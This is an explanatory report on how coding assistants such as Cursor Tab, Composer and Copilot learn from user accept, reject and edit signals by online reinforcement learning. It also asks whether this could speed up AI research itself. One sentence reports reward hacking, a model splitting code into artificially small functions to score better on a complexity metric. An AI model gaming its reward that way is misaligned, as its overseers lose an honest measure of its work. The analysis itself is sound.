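# Online reinforcement learning in coding assistants and its bearing on the automation of AI research

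## Coding assistants, learning from use, and the question about AI research

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change software for their users. Each one runs on a large language model, a neural network first trained to continue text, including computer code. A developer types a few characters or describes a task in ordinary English, and the assistant produces code. Because the assistant works inside the developer's editor or command line, the company that sells it may be able to observe whether the developer kept the code, rewrote it or complained about it. Some companies now train their models on those observations. AI laboratories also use coding assistants in their own research. Together, these two practices raise the question of whether what a model learns from ordinary programmers could help automate the development of better AI.

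### Completion models and coding agents

A completion model proposes the next edit while a developer types. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, calls its version Tab. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model predicts the user's next step every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the editor displays the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough. The user presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. GitHub, a large host of source code, offers a similar feature in Copilot. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub attributes successive revisions of the underlying models to feedback from developers.

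A coding agent takes on a whole task. For example, a developer might ask it to fix a bug that logs users out when they change their password. The agent searches the project, opens the files that look relevant, edits one of them, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the model behind Cursor's own agent, describes this process formally. The model starts with a prompt, x, and an environment, which consists of the project's files and an isolated container in which code can run. It then takes a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Each action makes one or more tool calls, such as a command to open a file, and each call returns a response. The model chooses each action based on the prompt and all previous actions and responses. Engineers call the whole sequence a rollout, and its result is the final state of the files.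 Users also ask agents to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs.

Feedback on a completion is easier to train on than feedback on an agent's work. A completion is one small proposal that the developer accepts or ignores almost at once. An agent may make a hundred decisions before the developer looks at anything, and a reply like "still broken" does not identify which decision was wrong.

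### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does, without showing it a correct answer. Suppose a developer has just written a line that opens a file, and the cursor is now on the next line. The code and the cursor position make up the *state*. The model's possible *actions* are to suggest reading the whole file at once, suggest a loop that reads it line by line, or show nothing. It gives these actions probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, picks one at random using those probabilities, and shows the loop. The developer presses Tab, and the training system records a *reward* of +1. The *update* then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the loop becomes more probable in this state. If the developer had ignored the suggestion, the reward could have been −1, and the update would have made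 the loop less probable.

Jain gives the rule behind such updates, known as the policy gradient ("policy" is the technical word for the model as a chooser of actions):

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the state, a for the action, R for the reward and π for the probability the model gives that action in that state. To apply the rule, one computes, for each action the model took, the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages over many cases. The result is the direction to move the weights to raise the average reward.

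If the model in the example had just one adjustable score per action, converted into probabilities with a softmax, one update with a step size of 0.5 after the developer accepted the loop would raise the loop's probability from 30 to about 43 per cent. The probability of reading the whole file would drop to 39 per cent, and that of showing nothing to 18. If the developer had rejected the loop, its probability would have fallen to about 20 per cent. Real models don't have separate scores for each situation. They use the same weights for every suggestion, so an update based on one developer's response also changes what the model suggests to other people working on similar code. This makes the feedback valuable, but it is also why trainers average over large batches, since a developer may ignore a good suggestion simply because they were interrupted.

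Agents usually receive a reward only at the end of an attempt. Cursor's trainers score each attempt on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice, then apply the final reward to everything the model wrote. Training therefore reinforces the useful and useless steps in a successful attempt equally. Useful steps receive more reinforcement than useless ones only over many attempts of varying quality.

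The reward is always a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention a model that splits code into artificially small functions because they score better on a complexity metric.

### Four sources of training signal

Public code is the oldest and largest source of training data. Trainers have the model predict the next fragment of existing programs and correct it when it is wrong. This teaches the model what programs normally look like in many languages and styles. But published programs are mostly finished products, and they seldom preserve the vague request that started the work or the attempts that failed. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model trained by another company, and gave it more of this predictive training, mostly on code, before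 beginning reinforcement learning.

Companies also pay labellers, often programmers, to write model answers or mark which of two outputs is better. Labellers can assess qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether a colleague would find the code readable. But each judgement costs money, and the labeller does not have to work with the program afterwards. Jain wrote in 2025 that most language model providers relied on fixed datasets or paid labellers, and released a new model to users only every few months.

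A simulated environment replaces the human judge with a program. The trainers set up a copy of a software project, give the model tools for working on it, describe a problem and attach a scorer, typically automated tests that pass only if the problem is fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an evaluation with the same structure for an AI research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes correctness checks. Because people set the goal and the measure in advance, the model can repeatedly change the code and time it without supervision. According to Jackson and colleagues, simulated environments are the main way of training coding models, and programming suits them unusually well. A computer can reproduce a programmer's machine far more faithfully than a robot's physical surroundings, but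 it does a poor job of reproducing the person who gives the instructions.

That person is present in the fourth source, deployment experience, which consists of records of what a model did for real users and how they and their software responded. The records may show that a developer accepted a completion, that an agent's edit was still in the project some time later, or that the user's next message sounded annoyed. The user had a real need and often knew things about the project that no scorer contains. But nobody set out to grade the model's work, so the company has to infer approval from behaviour that also has other causes.

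Companies mix these sources. Cursor has trained its agent models on public code, simulated environments and real use in successive stages, so it is not possible to tell from an improvement in the finished product alone which source produced it.

### Learning online and learning from logs

A company can train models on deployment experience in two ways. It can store records for months and train a later model on them. Or it can deploy the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) to users, score what it does, update it, and deploy the updated checkpoint to collect the next batch of data. This second method is online reinforcement learning, which Cursor calls real-time RL when it runs on Cursor's production traffic.

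The policy gradient explains why training needs fresh data: its formula averages over actions drawn from the model being updated. In the file-reading example, the model showed the loop 30 per cent of the time when it produced the data but would show it 43 per cent of the time after one update, so the stored records no longer match the model. Jain notes that after each update to Tab, Cursor has samples only from the previous policy and must release the new checkpoint to users to get new ones. Reweighting the old records can correct for the mismatch, but as the two models drift apart, a few records dominate the estimate and make it erratic. Reweighting also cannot recover how users would have reacted to a suggestion that the old model never made. Jackson and colleagues add that training on data from an older version raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

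Engineers can still use old logs to find common failures, turn those failures into new simulated tasks, or train a later model to imitate the sessions that went well. These methods also carry information from deployment into the next model, but more slowly than online training does. Simulated training can also use fresh data. Cursor tries to keep the model that generates its simulated rollouts close to the model being trained, and even replaces the weights in the middle of a rollout. "Online" training on real use therefore combines two separate properties, fresh data and real users, and an advantage of one is not necessarily an advantage of the other.

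### What AI research consists of

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes work on data, algorithms and tools, and on hardware where it contributes to better AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), sorting more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies into six categories. Its approach is borrowed from O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same six categories to the work that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. The table shows how much programming each category involves, judged largely by the lists of scientists' and engineers' tasks in *When AI Builds AI*.

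| Phase | What it covers | How much of it is programming |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Which projects to start or continue, and where resources go | Almost none |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little; the output is a plan |
| Build | Code and datasets | Nearly all |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | A good part: launching jobs, watching them, repairing failures |
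| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Some: scripts and charts, but not the interpretation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Almost none |

The borders between these phases are partly a matter of convention. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts writing and debugging code as part of *designing* an experiment, while Epoch AI gives it a separate phase. Epoch AI also considered sorting tasks by the stages of a model's training but decided against it, partly because writing code for experiments would have appeared repeatedly across the stages. Programming is spread through most of the research process and makes up nearly all of one phase, but a better programmer does not necessarily speed up the whole process in proportion. OpenAI describes research as a sequence in which a failure at any step can hold up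 everything else, and expects the tasks that resist automation to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### From usage to research, and back

The most dramatic possibility in this area is a software-only intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues trace the phrase "intelligence explosion" to the computer scientist I. J. Good, writing in 1964. In the software-only version, AI systems become able to do all of AI research and improve AI software (model designs, training methods, data) while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable, or lets more copies of them run on the same chips, so they find the next improvements sooner. But good ideas also tend to become harder to find. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and slows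 down if it achieves less than that. Fixed hardware could also limit progress directly, since researchers of any kind need computing power to run experiments, and training a new model takes time. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible but describe the empirical evidence for such runaway scenarios as limited.

Nobody needs to accept that hypothesis to take an interest in a more modest loop, which has three links:

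- Usage improves coding models.
- Better coding models speed AI research.
- Faster research produces better coding models.

Coding assistants are the suggested link between learning from use and automating AI research because the product that companies sell to developers is also a tool for building models. Chan and colleagues call software engineering "a key component of AI R&D" and observe that the leading laboratories have aimed products such as Codex and Claude Code at it. A model that learns from a web developer's session how to find the cause of a crash may use the same skill on a crashed training run. Few other products have this property. A model that became excellent at drafting tenancy agreements, for example, would make money for its owner but do little to help build the next model. Toner and colleagues list building simulation environments and collecting datasets among the ordinary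 tasks of research engineers, so an agent that programs well can also help build the simulated tasks on which its successor trains.

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. A completion model could win more acceptances by learning when to stay silent, which pleases developers but doesn't help a laboratory run experiments. Coding agents could speed up research a great deal even if they had learned everything from public code and simulated tasks, so their success wouldn't show that usage data is valuable. Faster research could mainly produce cheaper chatbots or better image models rather than better coding models. The company that records the sessions also may not be the one that does the research. Even if all three links hold, their strength matters, because if each turn of the loop adds less than the one before, coding models will improve for a while and then level off.

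## How completion models learn from accepted and rejected suggestions

A completion model suggests code at almost every pause in a developer's typing, and developers have no use for most of the suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, about 31 per cent of generated completions reach the screen and developers accept about 31 per cent of those, or roughly one in ten of all completions generated. The rest waste computing power, and those that reach the screen also distract the developer. Companies first used their records of acceptances and rejections to decide which suggestions to hide. Cursor then used such records to retrain the completion model itself.

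### Filters in front of the model

A filter is a small, fast model that estimates whether a suggestion is worth showing, without changing the completion model. Parth Thakkar, a programmer who took apart Copilot's editor extension in 2022, described one in *copilot internals*. Before the extension contacted the language model, it calculated a "contextual filter score" from 11 features, including the programming language, the developer's response to the previous suggestion, the time since that response and the last character before the cursor. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A closing round bracket just before the cursor had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one a weight of 0.932, which makes sense, since an opening bracket needs something after it. If the score was below 0.15, the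 extension did not send the request. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, though GitHub's engineers may have trained it to predict something else.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 Copilot suggestions while writing Python. They trained one model to predict acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent actions, and another that also used the suggestion itself. When the first model predicted rejection with enough confidence, the system could skip generating a suggestion. In a replay of sessions kept out of the training data, the system would have hidden 25.3 per cent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 per cent of those.

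A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9 per cent of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5 to 45.6 per cent, though they expect that figure to be too high. Recalculating from their numbers gives 38 per cent. Out of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The setting would have hidden 4.6 of those, leaving 17.9 accepted suggestions out of the 47.1 still shown. The acceptance rate would have risen by about two-thirds, but programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted.

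Old records can't show how people respond when an assistant shows fewer suggestions. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues ran live comparisons between users with and without a filter that hid some suggestions. With the filter, the acceptance rate rose by 33 per cent for Python, 47 per cent for Java and 48 per cent for Kotlin. The share of users' code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That drop was not statistically significant in groups of 62 to 151 people, but it agreed with what the team had calculated from old records. Because the filter only hid suggestions, acceptance rose without any improvement in the model's programming.

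### Cursor's reward for showing a suggestion

Cursor's engineers thought a filter would work, but they set out to train the Tab model not to produce bad suggestions because they wanted to use what it had already learned about code. A score based on 11 features takes little account of what the developer is writing. The Tab model has to read the surrounding code to make a suggestion, so it can better judge whether there is enough information to suggest anything.

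Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The training system rewards the model according to how developers respond to its suggestions. In Jain's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

These three numbers set a threshold. Let p be the probability that the developer accepts a suggestion, and let t be the lowest probability at which the company wants the model to show it. Acceptance earns 1 − t and rejection earns −t. The expected reward for showing the suggestion is then

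p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(−t) = p − t

Showing nothing earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward shows a suggestion only when p, the chance that the developer accepts it, is greater than the threshold t. The example sets t at 0.25. If p is 40 per cent, the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. If p is 10 per cent, the expected reward is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so it should show nothing. Nobody has to supply the model with p. Jain presumes that the model develops some internal estimate of p, or at least of whether it exceeds t, because it needs one to earn a high reward.

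The choice of t expresses how much an unwanted suggestion costs. At 0.25, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold of this kind from the programmer's time. If the suggestion appears without delay, showing it saves time on average when

p > V / (W − E)

where V is the time needed to check the suggestion, W the time needed to write the code after rejecting it, and E the time needed to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If checking takes two seconds, writing twelve and editing four, the threshold is 2 / (12 − 4), or 0.25. In practice these times are hard to predict. The team's best model of checking time explained only 13 per cent of the variation, so they fell back on predicting acceptance alone.

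The reward that Cursor uses in production also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to make more suggestions. Rewarding acceptance alone can favour short, simple suggestions, as GitHub found with Copilot. Cursor has not published the full formula, but *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) uses a similar one for ordinary English text. For a suggestion of L characters, the reward is (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts it and −αL − β if the user ignores it, where α represents the effort of reading each character and β the fixed effort of looking at the suggestion at all. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward is L(p − α) − β, so the threshold for showing the suggestion is α + β/L. When L is 1 and β is 0, this is Cursor's rule with α in place of t. A positive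 β makes short suggestions harder to justify, because looking at them saves only a few keystrokes.

### From rewards to a new checkpoint

The policy gradient rule follows from the quantity that training tries to raise, the average reward J:

J(θ) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)

As before, θ stands for the weights, s for the state, a for the action, π for the probability that the model gives that action, and R for the reward. P(s) is how often a state comes up among users, and each Σ is a sum over all possible states or actions. There are far too many states and suggestions for anyone to compute this sum, but it is possible to estimate how it changes with the weights. Write ∇θ for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity grows as each weight increases. Only π depends on θ, and calculus gives ∇θ π = π · ∇θ log π. Substituting this into the sum yields Jain's rule, here with the source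 of each case written out:

∇θ J(θ) = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ], with s ∼ P(s) and a ∼ π(a | s, θ)

E is the average over the states that users produce and the actions that the current model chooses. Cursor can obtain every part of the formula. The states come from its users, the actions and their probabilities come from the model, and the reward depends on whether the user presses Tab to accept the suggestion.

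An action with a reward of 0 adds nothing to this average, so training never directly reinforces showing nothing. The probability of showing nothing rises only indirectly, when a rejected suggestion loses probability and the other actions gain it. The model also has to keep trying suggestions, because if it always showed nothing in some situation, no developer could accept a suggestion there and training could not correct the mistake. JetBrains has the same problem with its filters. To train a new filter, de Moor and colleagues have to switch off the old one, because it would bias the responses they collect.

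Cursor's need for on-policy data limits how often it can update the model. When Jain wrote, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. This allows 12 to 16 rounds a day, each covering about 25 to 33 million requests. The number of informative examples is smaller because Cursor shows no suggestion for many requests.

The published formula simplifies by leaving θ out of the term P(s). It assumes that the model's last suggestion has no effect on the next situation the developer faces, and it credits each suggestion only with the response to that suggestion. In an editor, an accepted suggestion changes the file and therefore the next state, and a bad suggestion can make the developer less patient with later ones. JetBrains measured an effect of this kind when it tested a model that decides whether to generate a completion. The engineers had set the model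 to block about 20 per cent of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 per cent. Users changed how they worked and created more occasions for completions. Cursor's production reward includes possible further suggestions, so it must capture some of these later effects.

Chitnis and colleagues studied how much a text completion model loses by ignoring later steps. Suppose someone has typed "th" and may want either "this" or "they". A model that considers only the present step may guess, while one that looks ahead may wait for the next letter to make the word clear. Across 500 common words, the two policies disagreed in at most about 2 per cent of states. In simulations with a user who accepted every correct suggestion, the researchers found no evidence that reinforcement learning increased typing speed compared with a fixed confidence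 threshold. Edits to a program are longer than words in a message and depend more on one another, so looking ahead may help more in code, but Cursor has not published a comparison.

In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, describe how they rebuilt Cursor's approach around Continue, an open-source coding plugin. They changed the plugin so that it reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. They couldn't use GRPO, a common training method, because it compares several answers to the same prompt and a user sees only one. Instead they used a form of PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the model.

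RLinf's developers did not have enough users to train a model on real accept and reject decisions, so they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 3,000 Python examples. Its average score on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model in the same family with 32 billion parameters scored 6.5. The experiment shows that the software works and that a small model can learn a judge's preferences. It doesn't reproduce Cursor's result, because it used no decisions from developers and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the completions in both training and testing.

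Academic researchers usually base the rewards for completion models on the code that the original programmer wrote, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026), for example, gives partial credit between 0 and 1, because exact matches are too rare to learn from, and adds a reward based on length to discourage superfluous lines. Rewards like these can improve the code a model writes, but they don't measure whether a developer wanted a suggestion at that moment.

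### Fewer suggestions or better code

Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes measured on equal traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Cursor did not publish its starting acceptance rate, but suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 30 per cent of them, giving 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. The new model would make 790 suggestions with an acceptance rate of 38.4 per cent, giving about 303 acceptances and 487 rejections, which is 213 fewer rejections than before.

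Withholding bad suggestions could by itself produce most of this improvement. If the old model had withheld 210 of its 1,000 suggestions, all of which developers would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen from 30 to 38 per cent, a relative increase of 27 per cent. A real filter would also withhold some good suggestions. At the error rate of Mozannar and colleagues' more cautious setting, 11 of the 210 would be good, leaving 289 acceptances and a relative increase of 22 per cent. The remaining 14 acceptances, from 289 to 303, could come from better judgement about when to make a suggestion, from better code, or from both. Cursor's two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

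GitHub has seen the same pattern without training on live acceptances. Copilot's next edit suggestions feature resembles Tab. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning with a large language model as the grader. To make the model suggest edits less readily, GitHub's engineers also added training examples in which the right answer was to change nothing, and adjusted the threshold for showing a suggestion. The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the two changes, assuming equal traffic.

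| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit suggestions, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub credits the April release with a strong improvement in quality. The model made more suggestions, and developers accepted a larger share of them, which looks more like the result of a model becoming better at programming. GitHub made the May release in response to complaints about too many suggestions, and the May figures are close to Tab's.

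Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, an account of a rival completion model, points out that a company can raise its acceptance rate just by making predictions less often. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of predictions constant and used reinforcement learning to get more useful code into each one. The average prediction grew by 54 per cent in characters while the acceptance rate stayed the same. The improvement did not come from reinforcement learning alone, since the engineers also removed irrelevant instructions from the model's prompt and gave it better information about related files. Still, the result shows that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train what a model suggests as well as when it makes suggestions, depending on the reward they choose.

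Tab's published result is good evidence that online reinforcement learning can teach a model when developers want help. This skill draws on an understanding of code, but it also depends on the developer. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion. Adding those labels to a model that predicted acceptance raised its accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, so much of what determines whether a suggestion is accepted is not in the code. Tab therefore supports the first link in the loop, the claim that usage improves coding models, only in a narrow sense. Usage made the model better at judging when to offer code, but Cursor's figures do not establish that the code itself got much better.

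### Training on the code that users leave behind

A rejection shows trainers that a suggestion was unwelcome but not what the developer wanted instead, which the developer often goes on to type. Copilot's extension was already collecting this later code in 2022. Thakkar found that the extension captured the surrounding code 30 seconds after a developer accepted or rejected a suggestion, and he suspected that GitHub used these snapshots for training.

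GitHub first trained its model for next edit suggestions on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests leave out intermediate edits and abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no cases where the right decision is to leave the code alone. GitHub's engineers then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a model trained on those did better than the ordinary ones. GitHub also reports, in *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, that adding data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. JetBrains uses a different offline method. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe training a completion model on pairs of better and worse outputs,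 using feedback from real-world use to suppress unhelpful completions.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent method that uses the developer's finished code as the training target. The method uses records from CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. If, for example, a developer has written a function's heading and the cursor sits in the empty space between that heading and the next function, the system stores the text before and after the cursor as two anchors. It treats the work as unfinished as long as both anchors remain in the file and the cursor stays between them. When the developer edits another file or changes one of the anchors, the system takes the text now between them as the code the developer wanted.

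This may be forty lines, far more than a completion model should suggest at once. A larger language model therefore cuts the code down to the piece the developer needed at the time, with instructions not to change its logic. Another automated check discards examples in which the context calls for no suggestion but the record contains code, or the reverse. It also removes invalid code and passwords. Finally, the engineers include one example with an empty answer for every ten with code, because training on too many empty answers makes a model less likely to suggest anything. They also include fewer trivial completions, such as a closing bracket, and more of medium length.

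Training then works by imitation. It minimises

−Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | prefix, suffix, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

where the prefix and suffix are the code before and after the cursor, the c's are the successive fragments of the developer's code, and P is the probability that the model gives each fragment after seeing the ones before it. There is no reward and no policy gradient. The target comes from the user's file, so a record remains usable even when an older version of the model was running at the time, and the engineers need not release a checkpoint between training steps. Each example also contains much more information than Tab's single number, because it shows the model what to write. On the other hand, finished code does not reveal whether the developer would have welcomed a suggestion, and so Tencent's engineers have to decide how many examples of silence to include. When the developer did accept a suggestion,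 the finished code may simply be the model's own output, and imitating it teaches the model little.

The main experiments used 50,000 examples to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among external users, the acceptance rate was 25.01 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data and 37.55 per cent for the Echo model. The Echo model's rate was higher in every reported group of programming languages.

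During the five-month rise, the engineers kept changing how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the examples, so the rise reflects a better method of turning records into training data rather than accumulating experience. Changes in the users or their projects may also have contributed, because Dong and colleagues do not describe a group of users who stayed on the original model throughout. The external result is stronger evidence because it compares the two models within the same product, though the team does not give the number of users or explain how it assigned them to a model. It also makes it less likely that the model had merely memorised the habits of Tencent's own programmers. Neither result isolates the value of the users' code, since the larger language model's judgement shaped every example. Using that model to prepare examples from public code in the same way would help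 to separate its contribution from that of the users' code.

The generation rate, the share of code written in a session that came from the model, better reflects the content of suggestions. It rose from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent inside Tencent and from 36.05 to 40.58 per cent outside. In relative terms, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose by 39 per cent and the generation rate by only 9 per cent. If accepted suggestions account for the generated code, the Echo model must have made fewer suggestions for the amount of code written, had shorter ones accepted, or both. Some of the rise in its acceptance rate therefore seems to come from restraint, as with Tab. But restraint alone is unlikely to raise the share of code that a model contributes, and JetBrains' filter appeared to lower it. Echo is therefore better evidence than Tab that real use can teach a model what to write.

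The Tencent result is weaker evidence that more use keeps producing better models. Tencent's developers make about 2.7 million completion requests a day, so the 50,000 examples amount to less than 2 per cent of one day's traffic. Careful selection seems to have mattered more than volume, and GitHub likewise found that a small, well-chosen set of editing data beat a larger, less curated one. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of volume by training on between 30,000 and 200,000 examples, using Python only. They tested the models on a private set of problems and scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an output matches a reference text. Scores generally rose with the amount of data, apart from some outliers that the team attributes to unstable training. The team concludes that deployment offers an inexhaustible supply of improvement. But correct code gets a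 low BLEU score if it looks different from the reference, and BLEU does not measure whether developers would accept the code. Even 200,000 examples are less than a tenth of Tencent's daily requests, far below the volumes on which the claim depends.

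## How coding agents are trained on live user sessions

Cursor has extended online reinforcement learning from Tab to Composer, the model behind its agent, even though an agent's work is much harder to score than a completion. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. A few other companies and research groups have published methods for training agents on users' reactions, but these methods mostly use stored records.

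### Why an agent's session is hard to score

Robinson (2025), in *Building Cursor Composer*, estimates that an agent doing realistic work uses hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and makes hundreds of tool calls. One bad decision may spoil the result, or the agent may make several and recover. The user mostly reacts to the result, and working out which decisions led to that reaction is called the credit assignment problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to call an unavailable tool, gets an error message and carries on. One error among hundreds of calls hardly changes the final reward, so training on that reward does little to stop the model from repeating it.

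It is also harder to tell whether a user is satisfied with an agent's work, because no single key accepts it. Developers may keep an edit, rewrite half of it or delete it the next morning. If they send another message, the first attempt may have failed, or it may have worked and they have moved on. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in a stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) as a reliable sign of failure. Many replies are less clear. Feedback also takes longer to arrive than it does for a completion. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit.

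A real user also gives the agent only one attempt at each request, because a developer who asks for a bug fix doesn't want to grade several versions of it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks, the company that runs the model during Composer's simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he explains that the model may try the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulated environment. Comparing the attempts that go well with those that go badly gives a much more precise signal.

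### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Each cycle starts with users working with the current Composer checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them. Software in the editor turns what they do into signals. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the signals into rewards, which the training system uses to update all the model's weights. Before release, engineers test the new checkpoint to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse. If it passes, they deploy it and the next cycle begins. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint four or five times a day.

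Cursor has not disclosed how it calculates the reward. Cassano declined to discuss it with Sequoia Capital, beyond saying that his team looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. Heule and Katz describe two quality measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools. One, Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code changes still in the project after fixed periods. The other uses a language model to judge from the user's replies whether they were satisfied. Cursor has not said that it trains Composer on these measures, though they would suit a reward.

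Cursor's tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that a tracking tool links finished code to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives both a task and a known solution. According to the Composer 2 report, the median task description is 390 characters long, while the median solution changes 181 lines. In two public benchmarks that Cursor uses for comparison, the median solution changes 7 to 10 lines. Cursor also tests behaviour, such as whether the agent leaves the code alone when the user only asks a question, and how it handles an interruption.

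This check can detect a checkpoint that has learned to please users but lost some of its ability to program. It is less good at detecting one that programs well but is worse to use. Jain notes that an agent's output can pass an automated grader and still feel worse to a developer, which is why Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic.

Real-time RL also needs a good model to start from. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad agent, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated environments, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Failures in production waste customers' time, which limits how far the live model can experiment with unusual approaches.

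### Why the batches are large and the data fresh

The reward from a live session depends on how well the model worked, how difficult the task was and the temperament of the user. Simulated training can remove much of the effect of difficulty by having the model attempt the same task many times. If the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, for example, it might succeed in three of 16 attempts. The trainers subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so training reinforces what the model did in the three successes. In production the model gets one attempt, which will probably fail, and the failure doesn't show whether the model made a poor choice or the task was very hard.

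In principle, difficulty does not push training in the wrong direction. Let b(s) be the part of the reward that depends only on the situation s in which the model acts. Its average contribution to the policy gradient is

E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · b(s) ] = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s, θ) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1. But the contribution is zero only on average. In a batch of limited size, the model may happen to have tried one approach on easy tasks and another on hard ones, and the update will then favour the first approach for no good reason. This random error shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so halving it takes four times as many.

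Changes in an agent's behaviour may have only small effects on user satisfaction. If checking for side effects raised the share of satisfied users from 70 to 71 per cent, an experiment would need about 33,000 sessions with the check and 33,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A training update doesn't require that much certainty about each effect, since errors in one update can cancel out over later ones. But an update based on a few hundred sessions would be mostly noise.

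Billions of tokens may contain relatively few judgements. If a session averages 200,000 tokens, a batch of five billion tokens contains 25,000 sessions, whereas each round of Tab's training covers at least 25 million requests. Many of Composer's sessions are probably shorter, so a batch may contain more of them, but an agent still gets much less feedback than a completion model for the same amount of text.

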